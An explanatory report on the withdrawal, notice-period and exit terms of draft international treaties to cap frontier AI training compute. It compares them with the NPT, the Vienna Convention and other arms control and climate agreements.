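# Withdrawal, expiry and review clauses in draft international AI agreements

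## The clauses, the drafts and the law that applies when a treaty is silent

Most treaties end with a few articles on how a party may leave, how long the obligations last, and when the parties must meet to review them. Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published several drafts of an international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The closing articles of these drafts follow older arms control texts, above all the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them. No government has adopted any of the drafts, so their exit terms have no track record of their own.

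A withdrawal clause lets one party leave a treaty while it stays in force for the others. Some treaties call leaving "denunciation". Most arms control treaties use a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The state must give advance notice of its decision, and the treaty still binds it during the notice period. After that it is a non-party, like a state that never joined.

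Under a sunset clause, the treaty or some of its limits lapse for all parties on a set date unless they extend them. No government has to announce anything or give a reason. Writers on AI agreements also discuss relaxation conditions, which loosen or end the limits when a stated event occurs, such as proof that a risk is under control, rather than on a set date.

A review clause requires the parties to hold a conference at set intervals to examine how the treaty is working, but it does not release any party from its obligations. Depending on the rest of the text, the conference may be able only to discuss and recommend changes, or it may be able to reset the treaty's limits itself.

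These distinctions are less clear when only a few parties matter. If one side leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends. An agreement among a hundred states would formally survive the departure of the United States or China, but a limit on frontier AI would probably achieve little without both countries.

### The drafts

Most of the drafts rely on a compute limit, a maximum number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that anyone may use to train an AI system. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a system can do, but a limit on it is practical because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count.

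*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains the earliest of these drafts, the "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence". The treaty forbids systems above 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards for those between 10^21 and 10^24. It commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, which would enforce the 10^24 limit, adjust it, and lift it given compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely. The treaty would enter into force after two ratifications. It has a supreme-interests clause and a yearly review conference, but no expiry date.

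A year later, the campaign group ControlAI published a broader plan, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge, Kasten and colleagues, 2024). It calls first for preventing anyone from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for twenty years. It then calls for international institutions sturdy enough to withstand geopolitical rivalry. Humanity would wait until the last phase to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

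A milder proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty of Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers could keep working above a compute threshold as long as AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, were convinced that the risk was acceptable. If the institutes found otherwise, governments would have to pause the work. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. The proposal has no single new central agency, although Scholefield and colleagues think an international body might usefully carry out inspections. It is a list of provisions, not a treaty text, and includes nothing on withdrawal, expiry or review conferences.

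The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that holds that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It has published two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, restricts research that would make training more efficient, and moves all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. An International Superintelligence Agency runs the system under a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most council decisions need only a majority.

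The revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), keeps the ceiling but changes the governance. The council now starts with two members, the United States and China, who decide by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body does the agency's work. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes it as a bilateral agreement that other nations join later. The earlier and revised versions both have unlimited duration, a supreme-interests clause and a review every three years.

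The exact numbers in these articles don't deserve much weight. The website draft says that its writers are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that many of its figures are guesses.

Only one of the works, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), is mainly about how an agreement should end. It takes a compute limit as given and assumes that the NATO members and China have signed while some weaker states stay outside. A new organization would spend a fixed first period working out conditions for relaxing the limit, which the parties would accept or reject, and a state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Finke also reviewed the closing articles of older treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None specified criteria that would void the whole treaty. They dealt mainly with states that want to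 leave before the treaty has reached its goal, and the AI drafts follow them in this.

### What governments have agreed

Unlike these unofficial texts, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI was negotiated by governments. It is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It enters into force only after five signatories, at least three of them Council members, have ratified it. It is a framework convention, which states broad duties and leaves the detail for later. Because it contains no compute limit, a state that left it would gain no head start in an AI race, so its exit terms are a poor guide to the problem that the drafts face.

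As of December 2026, talks between the United States and China have produced no published text that caps training or sets up an inspecting agency. The two governments did agree in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, an agreement that Scher and colleagues treat as a foundation for further commitments. At the United Nations, member states committed to an independent scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The General Assembly set up that panel in August 2025, along with a regular dialogue among governments, but the panel assesses evidence and cannot bind anyone. No official exit, expiry or review clause therefore exists for a limit on frontier AI, so only the drafts can be examined.

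### When the treaty says nothing

Some treaties have no withdrawal clause, either by design or because the states could not agree on one. General international law then applies. The main text is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* identifies at least thirteen articles in the Convention on exit and termination that apply when the parties have not written their own rules. China is a party to the Convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law.

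Suppose the United States, China and forty other states agree to a treaty that sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and creates an agency to inspect data centres, but has no provision on withdrawal. A few years later, one of them wants to leave.

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows a state to leave a treaty either under the treaty's own provisions or at any time with the consent of all the parties. The first option is unavailable when the treaty has no withdrawal provisions, and any party can block the second by refusing consent. A government that expects the departing state to start a forbidden training run has a strong reason to refuse.

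The state would then turn to Article 56, which covers treaties with no withdrawal clause. The presumption is that no party may withdraw unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Both exceptions would be open to argument. The state that wants to leave could point out that governments rarely give up their freedom permanently on a matter of national security, and that arms control treaties normally allow withdrawal. The other parties could reply that, because exit clauses are so common in this field, leaving one out looks deliberate, and that an unwritten right to leave makes little sense in a treaty meant to stop anyone, anywhere, from building a dangerous system. The negotiating record would probably matter more than either argument.

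Even if the state won that argument, Article 56(2), as reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), would require it to give at least twelve months' notice. That is as long as the notice period in MIRI's drafts and longer than the periods proposed by Miotti and Wasil and by Finke. A drafter who leaves out the withdrawal clause to tie states down may therefore get either a permanent commitment or one that states can leave after at least a year's notice, and will not know which until a state tries to leave.

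Under Article 62, a state may rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks the most likely case for an AI agreement is a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories have.

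That case is weaker than it first looks. The signatories' belief that they were ahead could well have been an essential basis of their consent, but the obligation itself, not to train above the ceiling, would be the same as before, even if keeping it had become more burdensome. The change would also be hard to call unforeseen. The MIRI drafts have whole paragraphs on what to do about non-parties, and Miotti and Wasil write into their articles that dangerous systems will need less compute over time as algorithms improve. The more carefully a treaty's drafters anticipate such changes, the harder it is for a state to invoke Article 62 when they happen. The article also bars a state from relying on a change that its own breach brought about, so a government could not secretly train a forbidden system and then cite the new balance of power as its reason for withdrawing.

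Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state that leaves no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but rights, obligations and legal situations that arose earlier from carrying out the treaty stand. In the imagined case, the state could train above the ceiling and send the inspectors home. It would remain answerable for any breach it committed as a member, and if it had validly transferred chips to another country, leaving would not by itself entitle it to get them back. But it would keep the data centres on its own soil, the engineers and whatever it had learned. Drafters who want a departing state to give up more than that must write it into the treaty, as MIRI's do.

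These articles determine whether the remaining parties can treat a departing state's later conduct as a breach, which may lead to sanctions and loss of reputation, but they cannot physically keep the state in the treaty. An express withdrawal clause does not prevent all such disputes. The NPT has one, and its parties still disagree over whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

### Why the exit is in dispute

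The case for a usable exit rests partly on the powers an agency would hold. Under the website draft, it could order a pause in a training run, and its director-general could immediately lower the compute ceiling for thirty days, after which a majority of the council could keep the lower ceiling in place. A government in the minority would be bound by a limit it had never accepted. Scher and colleagues, who want a strict agreement, admit that unchecked, overzealous actors could impose misguided restrictions, and that parts of the system are open to authoritarian abuse. If that happened, leaving would be a state's last remedy, and the prospect of losing members might keep the agency within its mandate. Finke adds that views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a state that sees no lawful way out becomes more likely to break the agreement while still a party to it.

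Scher and colleagues raise the opposing worry, that if one country withdraws and races for superintelligence, others might follow. They argue that the agreement therefore needs barriers to withdrawal. Easy withdrawal could also weaken the agreement well before anyone leaves. A government that knows its rival can lawfully leave within months has a reason to keep chips and staff ready for a breakout (a rapid attempt to develop the forbidden capability), and so does its rival. Their trust in the agreement could then fall each year even if both obey every limit.

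People who agree about AI risk can still disagree about whether a treaty should allow withdrawal, because the answer depends partly on how the rest of the treaty works and on which states remain outside it. The United States and China each hold a veto in MIRI's revised council, so they need an exit as protection against the agency less than a small member with no seat does. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause largely because some non-signatory might realistically develop frontier AI, and would leave the clause out if no such state existed.

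## How a state may withdraw, and how much notice it must give

The withdrawal articles in the AI drafts derive from one short paragraph of the NPT, Article X(1). In *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, Bunn and Rhinelander (2005) argue that the right it grants is not unconditional. Other lawyers think it is nearly unconditional. The disagreement is over a few phrases that the AI drafts have copied.

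### Article X(1), phrase by phrase

Each party has the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". This means that the right belongs to the state, so it needs no other party's permission to withdraw. The phrase does not add a condition that the state must meet.

A state may withdraw "if it decides" that certain conditions hold. Lawyers call this kind of clause self-judging because the withdrawing government makes the decision itself. Article X(1) does not require any court, conference or inspectorate to confirm it.

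The government has to decide that "extraordinary events" have taken place, but the treaty neither defines these nor gives examples. On an ordinary reading, the phrase covers shocks such as a neighbour's secret weapons programme or the loss of an ally's protection, but not burdens that a state knowingly accepted when it joined, such as the cost of inspections. Some governments already feared losing an ally's protection during the negotiations. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) write that Italy and West Germany worried that NATO might dissolve, and also wanted to keep open the option of a shared NATO nuclear force. The United States and the Soviet Union, which chaired the talks, needed such countries to join.

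The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", which here means nuclear weapons and their spread. Evans's *Assessing Iran's Possible Grounds for Withdrawal* considers whether Iran could leave the NPT after the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, reimposed sanctions and, in January 2020, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The collapse of the deal directly concerns Iran's nuclear programme. The killing was a grave act against the Iranian state, but its link to non-proliferation is much harder to show, and a withdrawal notice that relied on it alone would be weak.

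Finally, the events must "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. "Supreme interests" suggests survival or basic security, and probably not a commercial loss unless it is enormous. A state doesn't have to wait for the harm itself, since to jeopardize something is only to put it at risk. But the tense implies that the events have already happened, so a forecast that a rival may build a weapon would not qualify.

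The rest of the paragraph requires the state to notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance (the six months in Finke's appendix is a mistake). The state's notice must include a statement of the events that "it regards as" having jeopardized its supreme interests.

### The 1963 original

The right to withdraw, with its conditions, comes from Article IV of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. The United States had wanted to be able to withdraw if a country outside the treaty, above all China, began testing. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

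Nielsen and Simpson read the wording as a compromise between the American and Soviet positions. It makes withdrawal conditional, but it opens by recognizing that a sovereign state may leave anyway. The two governments disagreed about what the sentence meant, but it satisfied both because each could point to the half that supported its position. Lawyers still cite the two halves in this way.

The 1963 treaty also required three months' notice, but only to the other parties, and it did not require a state to give reasons. The 1968 NPT added the requirements to state reasons and to notify the Security Council. The argument that outsiders may judge a withdrawal from the NPT therefore relies mainly on these two additions.

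### Whether anyone else may judge the reasons

Bunn and Timerbaev think the duty to give reasons "clearly suggests" that the Security Council and the other parties may judge whether the reasons are adequate. They ask what the others could do if a state cited events that had no connection to nuclear proliferation, or that had not endangered its supreme interests. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, the drafters sent the notice to the Security Council so that it could deal with any withdrawal that might threaten international peace and security. This supports Bunn and Timerbaev's view, since the Council presumably has to assess the reasons critically to do that.

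The wording of Article X(1) gives considerable support to the view that a withdrawing state judges its own reasons. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Joyner, 2012) describes the provision as a right to withdraw unilaterally. The provision refers to the state's own opinion twice, once when the state "decides" and again when it lists what "it regards as" the relevant events. The drafters could have named someone to review that opinion, but they did not. Even without a reviewer, the required statement of events is useful because it makes a government put its case in public, where other governments can answer it.

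The legal effect of a withdrawal is a separate question from what other states may do about it. Helfer gives the general rule that an attempt to leave without meeting the treaty's conditions is ineffective, so the state remains a party and may be in breach, unless all the parties waive the conditions. This rule works well for procedure, because anyone can check whether a state sent a statement and waited three months. Part of the dispute over North Korea is about how to count that notice period. The rule works much less well for the supreme-interests test, because the treaty leaves that judgment to the state. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) includes a duty to act in good faith among the limits on withdrawal. That duty would probably rule out invented events, but it seems unlikely to rule out an exaggerated fear that a government sincerely holds.

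Other states' options depend less on the withdrawing state's reasons than Bunn and Timerbaev's argument suggests. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can act against a threat to peace whether or not the state that poses it left a treaty lawfully. It could therefore impose sanctions on a departing state without ruling on its stated reasons. But each of the five permanent members can veto such a decision, so the Council could not act against the United States or China if either withdrew from an AI agreement, however weak its reasons.

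### What the AI drafts keep and change

The table compares the NPT's withdrawal terms with those in the Council of Europe's convention on AI and in the draft AI agreements that propose any. The convention's terms come from the text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025).

| Text | Trigger | Reasons required | Recipient | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
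| NPT (1968) | The state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests | Yes | All other parties and the UN Security Council | 3 months |
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Same as the NPT | Yes | UN Secretary-General, as depositary | 6 months from receipt |
| MIRI website version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (September 2025) | Same as the NPT | No | International Superintelligence Agency | 12 months |
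| MIRI revised version, Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | Same as the NPT | No | Coalition Technical Body | 12 months |
| Finke (2026) | Extraordinary events | Not specified | Not specified | 4 months |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | None; a party may leave at any time | No | Secretary General of the Council of Europe | 3 months, then until the first of the next month |

Miotti and Wasil's withdrawal clause, Article XIII, is the closest to the NPT's. It also requires a withdrawing state to give its reasons, but it doubles the notice period to six months. The state must notify the UN Secretary-General, who as depositary keeps the treaty's official documents. The article does not mention the Security Council.

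MIRI's current terms are those of the revised version, which keeps the website version's trigger for withdrawal and twelve-month notice period but changes who receives the notice and who oversees the departure. A departing state deals with the agency in the website version, but in the revised version it must also cooperate with the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, while it gives up its AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body receives the notice, but the article does not require it to inform the other members. The United States and China would learn of the notice because another article entitles them to all the information the body receives. Smaller members might have to hear of it from them.

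MIRI's drafts leave out the statement of reasons, which in effect returns them to the 1963 model. Scher and colleagues do not explain the omission in their commentary on the article, though they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for it, and that convention does require a statement. Perhaps reasons matter less in a scheme that forbids superintelligence to members and non-members alike. But a state must still decide that extraordinary events have occurred, and if it need not tell anyone what they were, the other members could hardly argue that they were unrelated to AI. The other members would also not know whether the departing government had a grievance they could settle during the notice period, which is long enough for a negotiation.

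The copied withdrawal trigger would fit some events in an AI agreement better than others. If a non-party assembled a large stock of AI chips, that would clearly relate to the agreement's subject and could plausibly threaten a member's security. A decision by the agency to lower the compute limit would also relate to the subject, but it is harder to call extraordinary, since the members gave the agency that power when they joined. A government that wanted to withdraw over such a decision would have to argue that the agency had exceeded its mandate or that the consequences were far worse than anyone had expected. None of the drafts settles whether the decision would qualify, and because the clause is self-judging, the withdrawing government would in practice decide that alone.

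The Council of Europe convention does not require a triggering event before a party may withdraw. If a party's notice arrives on 10 January, its withdrawal takes effect on 1 May. Such easy withdrawal does little harm because the convention sets no compute limit. The convention also exempts national defence, does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and excludes most research on systems that are not yet in use.

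### How Finke arrives at four months

Finke is the only one of these writers to base a notice period on a hypothetical emergency. In it, a non-party that used to be far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the compute limit, which would put it roughly level with the leading signatories. It has nowhere to run the chips yet and is just starting to build a data centre. The notice period should be short enough to free the signatories from the limit in time to stay ahead.

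The notice period should therefore be no longer than the time the non-party needs to build a data centre. Finke assumes that the limit is about as much computation as one American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, and takes building times from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a site that draws a gigawatt of power takes twelve. Finke uses the shorter time and recommends four months' notice.

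The reasoning comes down to a subtraction. Call the building time B, and let D be the delay between the start of construction and the day a signatory gives notice. The signatory is free by the time the data centre opens if the notice period N satisfies

N ≤ B − D.

Finke's answer sets D, the delay before the signatory gives notice, to zero. This assumes that the signatory notices the construction, understands its purpose and decides to leave a major treaty, all on the first day. If those steps take two months and construction takes four, the longest workable notice period is two months. If construction takes twelve months, the longest workable period is twelve months with no delay and ten with a two-month delay.

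If a non-party built a data centre in four months, a signatory bound by MIRI's twelve-month notice period could not leave until at least eight months after the centre opened. Under Miotti and Wasil's six-month period, it would have to wait at least two months after the opening. The NPT's three-month period would let it leave by the time the centre opened if it gave notice within a month of the start of construction. If construction took twelve months, a signatory could leave by the opening under MIRI's period only if it gave notice as soon as construction began, while the other two periods would leave time to spare.

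The notice period can also be too short. A short period protects signatories from outsiders but leaves them less protected from one another. If notice is four months and the non-party really needs twelve, a signatory could give notice at the first sign of construction and have eight months to train without limits before its supposed competitor could start. The remaining members would have had only four months' warning.

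Finke says the estimate depends on signatories having no reliable way to prevent or predict a non-party's growth in computing power. With good monitoring, they might learn of the chip purchases before construction began, which would make D negative. Three months of early warning would lengthen a workable notice period from four months to seven, so one benefit of funding chip tracking is a slower and calmer exit for members.

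Construction times may change as well, and Finke warns that they could be shorter if the agreement restricts small, easily built data centres. The MIRI ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, for example, could be reached in a small data centre. The website draft gives the speed of an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, as 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would complete 10^24 operations in about 23 days. They would cost roughly $31 million at the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen. A non-party could put them in an existing building, and no usable notice period would be short enough to release the signatories from the agreement before the run ended.

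This matters less than it seems, because a non-party that trained a model at such a low ceiling would not be ahead of anyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, already took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows. The greater threat is a non-party that trains far above the ceiling, which would require the kind of data centre Finke has in mind. The notice period should therefore depend on the size of the training run that the signatories fear, which may be much larger than the ceiling.

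Signatories can also respond to an outsider without leaving. If they all see the same threat, they can raise the limit together. An individual right to leave matters when they disagree, for example because only one government believes the intelligence about the non-party. Under MIRI's drafts, leaving would not help even then, because a departing state gives up the chips it would need to compete. The drafts instead provide for sanctions against a dangerous non-party and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. Finke's notice period has to be short enough for a state to compete after leaving. Scher and colleagues had the opposite aim, and chose twelve months so that the departing state would have time to help the others confirm that it could not build dangerous AI.

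### Why Finke would sometimes leave the clause out

The emergency that justifies Finke's withdrawal clause can arise only if a non-party is capable of building frontier AI. If none is, members could still use the clause for worse reasons. Finke cites the disputed uses of the withdrawal clauses in the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, and contrasts them with the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

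The naval treaty limited the warships of five powers and had no supreme-interests clause. Any of the five could end it for all of them, at the end of 1936 or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. The lack of an earlier exit may have helped keep the treaty formally in force for its planned term, but it did not keep Japan in any longer.

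Under Finke's recommendation, members could still respond to cheating without a withdrawal clause, because the law of treaties separately allows parties to suspend or end a treaty after a material breach. But they would lose a lawful response to events that involve no breach by any member, such as a discovery that makes powerful AI cheap to train, or the agency itself going badly wrong. A government in that position would have to rely on the Vienna Convention's uncertain default rules and, at best, wait twelve months. That delay may be acceptable if no capable non-party exists.

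### How these periods compare with other treaties

Finke compares the four-month notice period with those in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010). Four months falls at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require longer notice.

But four months is ordinary for an arms control treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, both require three months' notice, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. The ABM Treaty and the first START treaty require six months. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is unusual in requiring twelve, and it also keeps a departing state bound while it is party to an armed conflict. MIRI's period is therefore long for the field. Scher and colleagues mention the one-year notice in the Outer Space Treaty as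 a precedent for it.

*The Continent of International Law*, a later book by Koremenos, reports that the length of notice varies systematically between agreements, as does the time a state must wait before it may use the clause at all, so these figures are not mere boilerplate. One explanation is that a long notice period reassures the states that stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) cites Koremenos and Nau for the idea that long waits make sudden opportunistic exits less likely and so encourage states to join. It also treats the right to leave as a kind of insurance in case other members quit or circumstances change. Long notice makes that insurance less useful, because a state that must wait a year to leave is less protected in a fast-moving emergency.

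Some treaties delay exit or its effects in other ways. Huikuri (2023) compares the International Monetary Fund, which a member can leave at any time, with the Paris climate agreement, which no party could leave during its first three years. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state has left. The AI drafts contain no initial waiting period, so under Miotti and Wasil's text or either of MIRI's, a state could give notice on the day the treaty took effect, before the agency had inspected anything. A waiting period of a year or two would prevent that, but it would also lock states in when they knew least about how the agency would behave.

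### Who can give notice inside a government

The clauses refer to decisions by a "party" and leave each country to determine who makes them. In the United States, the president does so in practice. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to making a treaty but does not specify who may end one. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress without deciding who had the power. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, also without a vote.

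The Paris Agreement shows that a treaty can slow a president's attempt to withdraw. As Huikuri recounts, President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the agreement allowed no exit for its first three years and then required at least twelve months' notice. The withdrawal took effect only in November 2020, and a new president brought the country back a few months later. When Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired and only the one-year notice requirement remained.

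A president acting alone could therefore start an American withdrawal from an AI agreement, and the notice period would determine whether a successor had a chance to stop it. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect. If an outgoing president gave twelve months' notice during the last year of a term, the next president could revoke it. With Finke's four-month notice period, the next president could revoke only a notice given in the last four months of the term.

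Congress could try to gain a say in the decision to withdraw. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could attach a similar condition to an AI treaty, but the courts have never ruled on whether such a condition binds a president. Even if they upheld it, their ruling might come after the notice period had ended.

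In some other countries, the legislature has more control over withdrawal. Odermatt (2017), in *Brexit and International Law*, notes that Prime Minister Theresa May gave notice of Britain's departure from the European Union only after Parliament had passed an act authorizing her to do so. Zuccari (2026) examines the rules on leaving treaties in African constitutions. In South Africa, a court ruled in 2017 that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the government revoked its notice before it took effect.

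China's constitution gives the decision to ratify or abrogate treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The Communist Party controls that body, so a vote there would be unlikely to delay a withdrawal that the leadership wanted. A limit on frontier AI would depend most on China and the United States, and in both countries very few people would have to agree before the government gave notice of withdrawal.

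## What a state must give up when it leaves

The NPT does not require a departing state to surrender anything. MIRI's drafts require a state to give up its large stocks of AI chips before it leaves. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they could readily find in the withdrawal provisions of earlier treaties. The other AI drafts contain no similar requirement.

### MIRI's exit procedure

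During the twelve-month notice period, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after withdrawal, including any system above the agreement's thresholds. The article sets no interim deadlines, so a state could put off most of the work until the last month.

The state's main task is to send every "covered chip cluster" out of its territory or make it permanently inoperable. A covered cluster is a set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. The state may keep sets at or below that limit. One set of 16 H100s, running at half speed, would need about four years to reach the 10^24 ceiling. But the state could keep hundreds of these sets, and once it left, the rule against networking them would no longer bind it.

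The state must also give up "ASI-enabling assets", which could help someone build artificial superintelligence. The article's only example is equipment for making advanced computer chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A country with a modern chip industry could therefore lose most of it by leaving, although as a member it could trade non-AI chips freely with other members.

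After twelve months the state becomes a non-party, but members can still take what the drafts call Protective Actions against it. These require credible evidence that the state is working towards superintelligence or is about to start, so leaving is not enough to trigger them. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, a member may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy them by military force. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government.

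The revised version keeps all these steps but changes who controls them.

| Step | Website version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing the removal of chips | The agency | Coalition Technical Body and members of the Executive Council |
| Approving where the chips go | The agency | Executive Council |
| Ordering an inspection of a suspected hidden site | Majority of a 15-member council | Consensus of the council, initially the United States and China |
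| Reviewing a Protective Action afterwards | Council, which reports to all parties | Council, with no duty to report to all parties |

Under the revised terms, a small state that leaves must hand its chips to whomever Washington and Beijing approve. If the United States or China leaves, then during the notice period it would still sit on the council that approves where its own chips go. Once it had left, its rival would be the only member unless the council had grown.

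The legal basis for using force against a former member is weak. The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and a training run is hard to describe as one. The former member accepted Protective Actions when it joined, and the Vienna Convention lets a treaty set its own rules for what happens after withdrawal. But the Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict, so this earlier consent probably would not legalize an attack that the Charter prohibits. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it withdrew from the NPT, as a precedent. The Council imposed those sanctions under its own powers, so they support similar Council action against a former member of an AI agreement, but not a unilateral strike by one government.

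### Whether this is still a right to leave

Formally, no other party can refuse a state's notice of withdrawal, and the drafts do not make withdrawal depend on finishing the removal of the chips. If the chips are still in place when the year ends, the state apparently leaves the agreement anyway. It would still be answerable for breaching its duties as a member, and the other parties would have a reason to suspect it of racing to develop AI.

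A state that leaves regains little in practice. It stops paying the agency, hosting inspectors and obeying research bans, but it no longer has the computing power to make much use of that freedom. Scher and colleagues say that a departing state forgoes the right to AI infrastructure. Leaving might still suit a government that objects to the inspections and can manage without large data centres. Most other governments would lose too much by leaving to threaten it convincingly when the agency oversteps.

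A government that has decided to race also has little reason to use the withdrawal procedure. Giving notice would start a year of chip removals that its rivals could watch, whereas it could keep its chips by cheating in secret or by breaking the agreement openly and all at once. The states most likely to follow the procedure are therefore those that other states have least reason to fear.

In an online discussion of the revised draft in November 2025, a commenter called the withdrawal terms "undercooked". The commenter asked what superpower would give a body power that it could never take back, and recalled that the Soviet Union had refused to put nuclear weapons under United Nations control after the Second World War. One of the draft's authors replied that they lacked expertise in this area and had little confidence in the specific terms, which they expected governments to negotiate heavily.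 But the author doubted that leaving would be attractive, because members would have chips to run existing AI models, while outsiders would either have none or risk having their AI work disrupted.

The commenter still doubted that the agreement could get started. If China proposed it, the United States might suspect China of trying to slow down the United States, and a worried president would still have to win the support of the necessary politicians and business leaders.

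The author's reply works for countries that depend on others for chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimated that about three factories worldwide make the central component of AI chips, a figure he called speculative. If members control those factories, most outsiders cannot replace what they give up. The reply is much weaker for a state that already has an enormous stock of chips or has such a factory on its own soil. The veto that the United States and China hold in the revised draft partly answers the commenter's objection, but it does not reduce what they would give up by leaving.

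### What governments proposed for the NPT

MIRI's terms partly resemble proposals that governments made after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003. These governments worried that a state could import nuclear technology as a member, promising to use it peacefully, and then leave and use it for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks such promises through inspections and accounting, known as safeguards. But the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the NPT requires normally lasts only while the state remains a party.

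The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) proposed a demanding version, in which all of a departing state's peaceful nuclear facilities and materials would stay under safeguards. The state would also have to stop using and freeze whatever it had acquired from other countries, so that the IAEA could supervise its dismantling or return. As in MIRI's drafts, this work would begin when the state gave notice. The European Union later recalled that agreement had seemed within reach at the 2005 review conference, but the conference did not adopt the proposal.

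The Security Council unanimously adopted a weaker version in Resolution 1887 in September 2009. The Council committed to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay", including the events the state cites as its reasons. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009).

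The resolution "encourages" exporting states to insist on a right to the return of equipment, and of any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with the imports, if the buyer ends or breaks its safeguards agreement. It also "urges" them to require that safeguards on their goods continue even if the buyer ends its agreement with the IAEA, but it does not legally oblige them to do either.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments now coordinate their export rules, had already agreed in 2005 that sellers and buyers should arrange fall-back safeguards in case the IAEA could no longer work in the buyer's country. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), the group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own laws.

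The right of return has advanced little since then. In the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022), twelve states asked that year's NPT review conference to encourage it, in almost the same words as the 2009 resolution. The conference ended without an agreed document, as did the one before it and the one after it, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). A right of return therefore exists only where an exporter has written it into an agreement with a buyer, as the United States does in many of its nuclear cooperation agreements.

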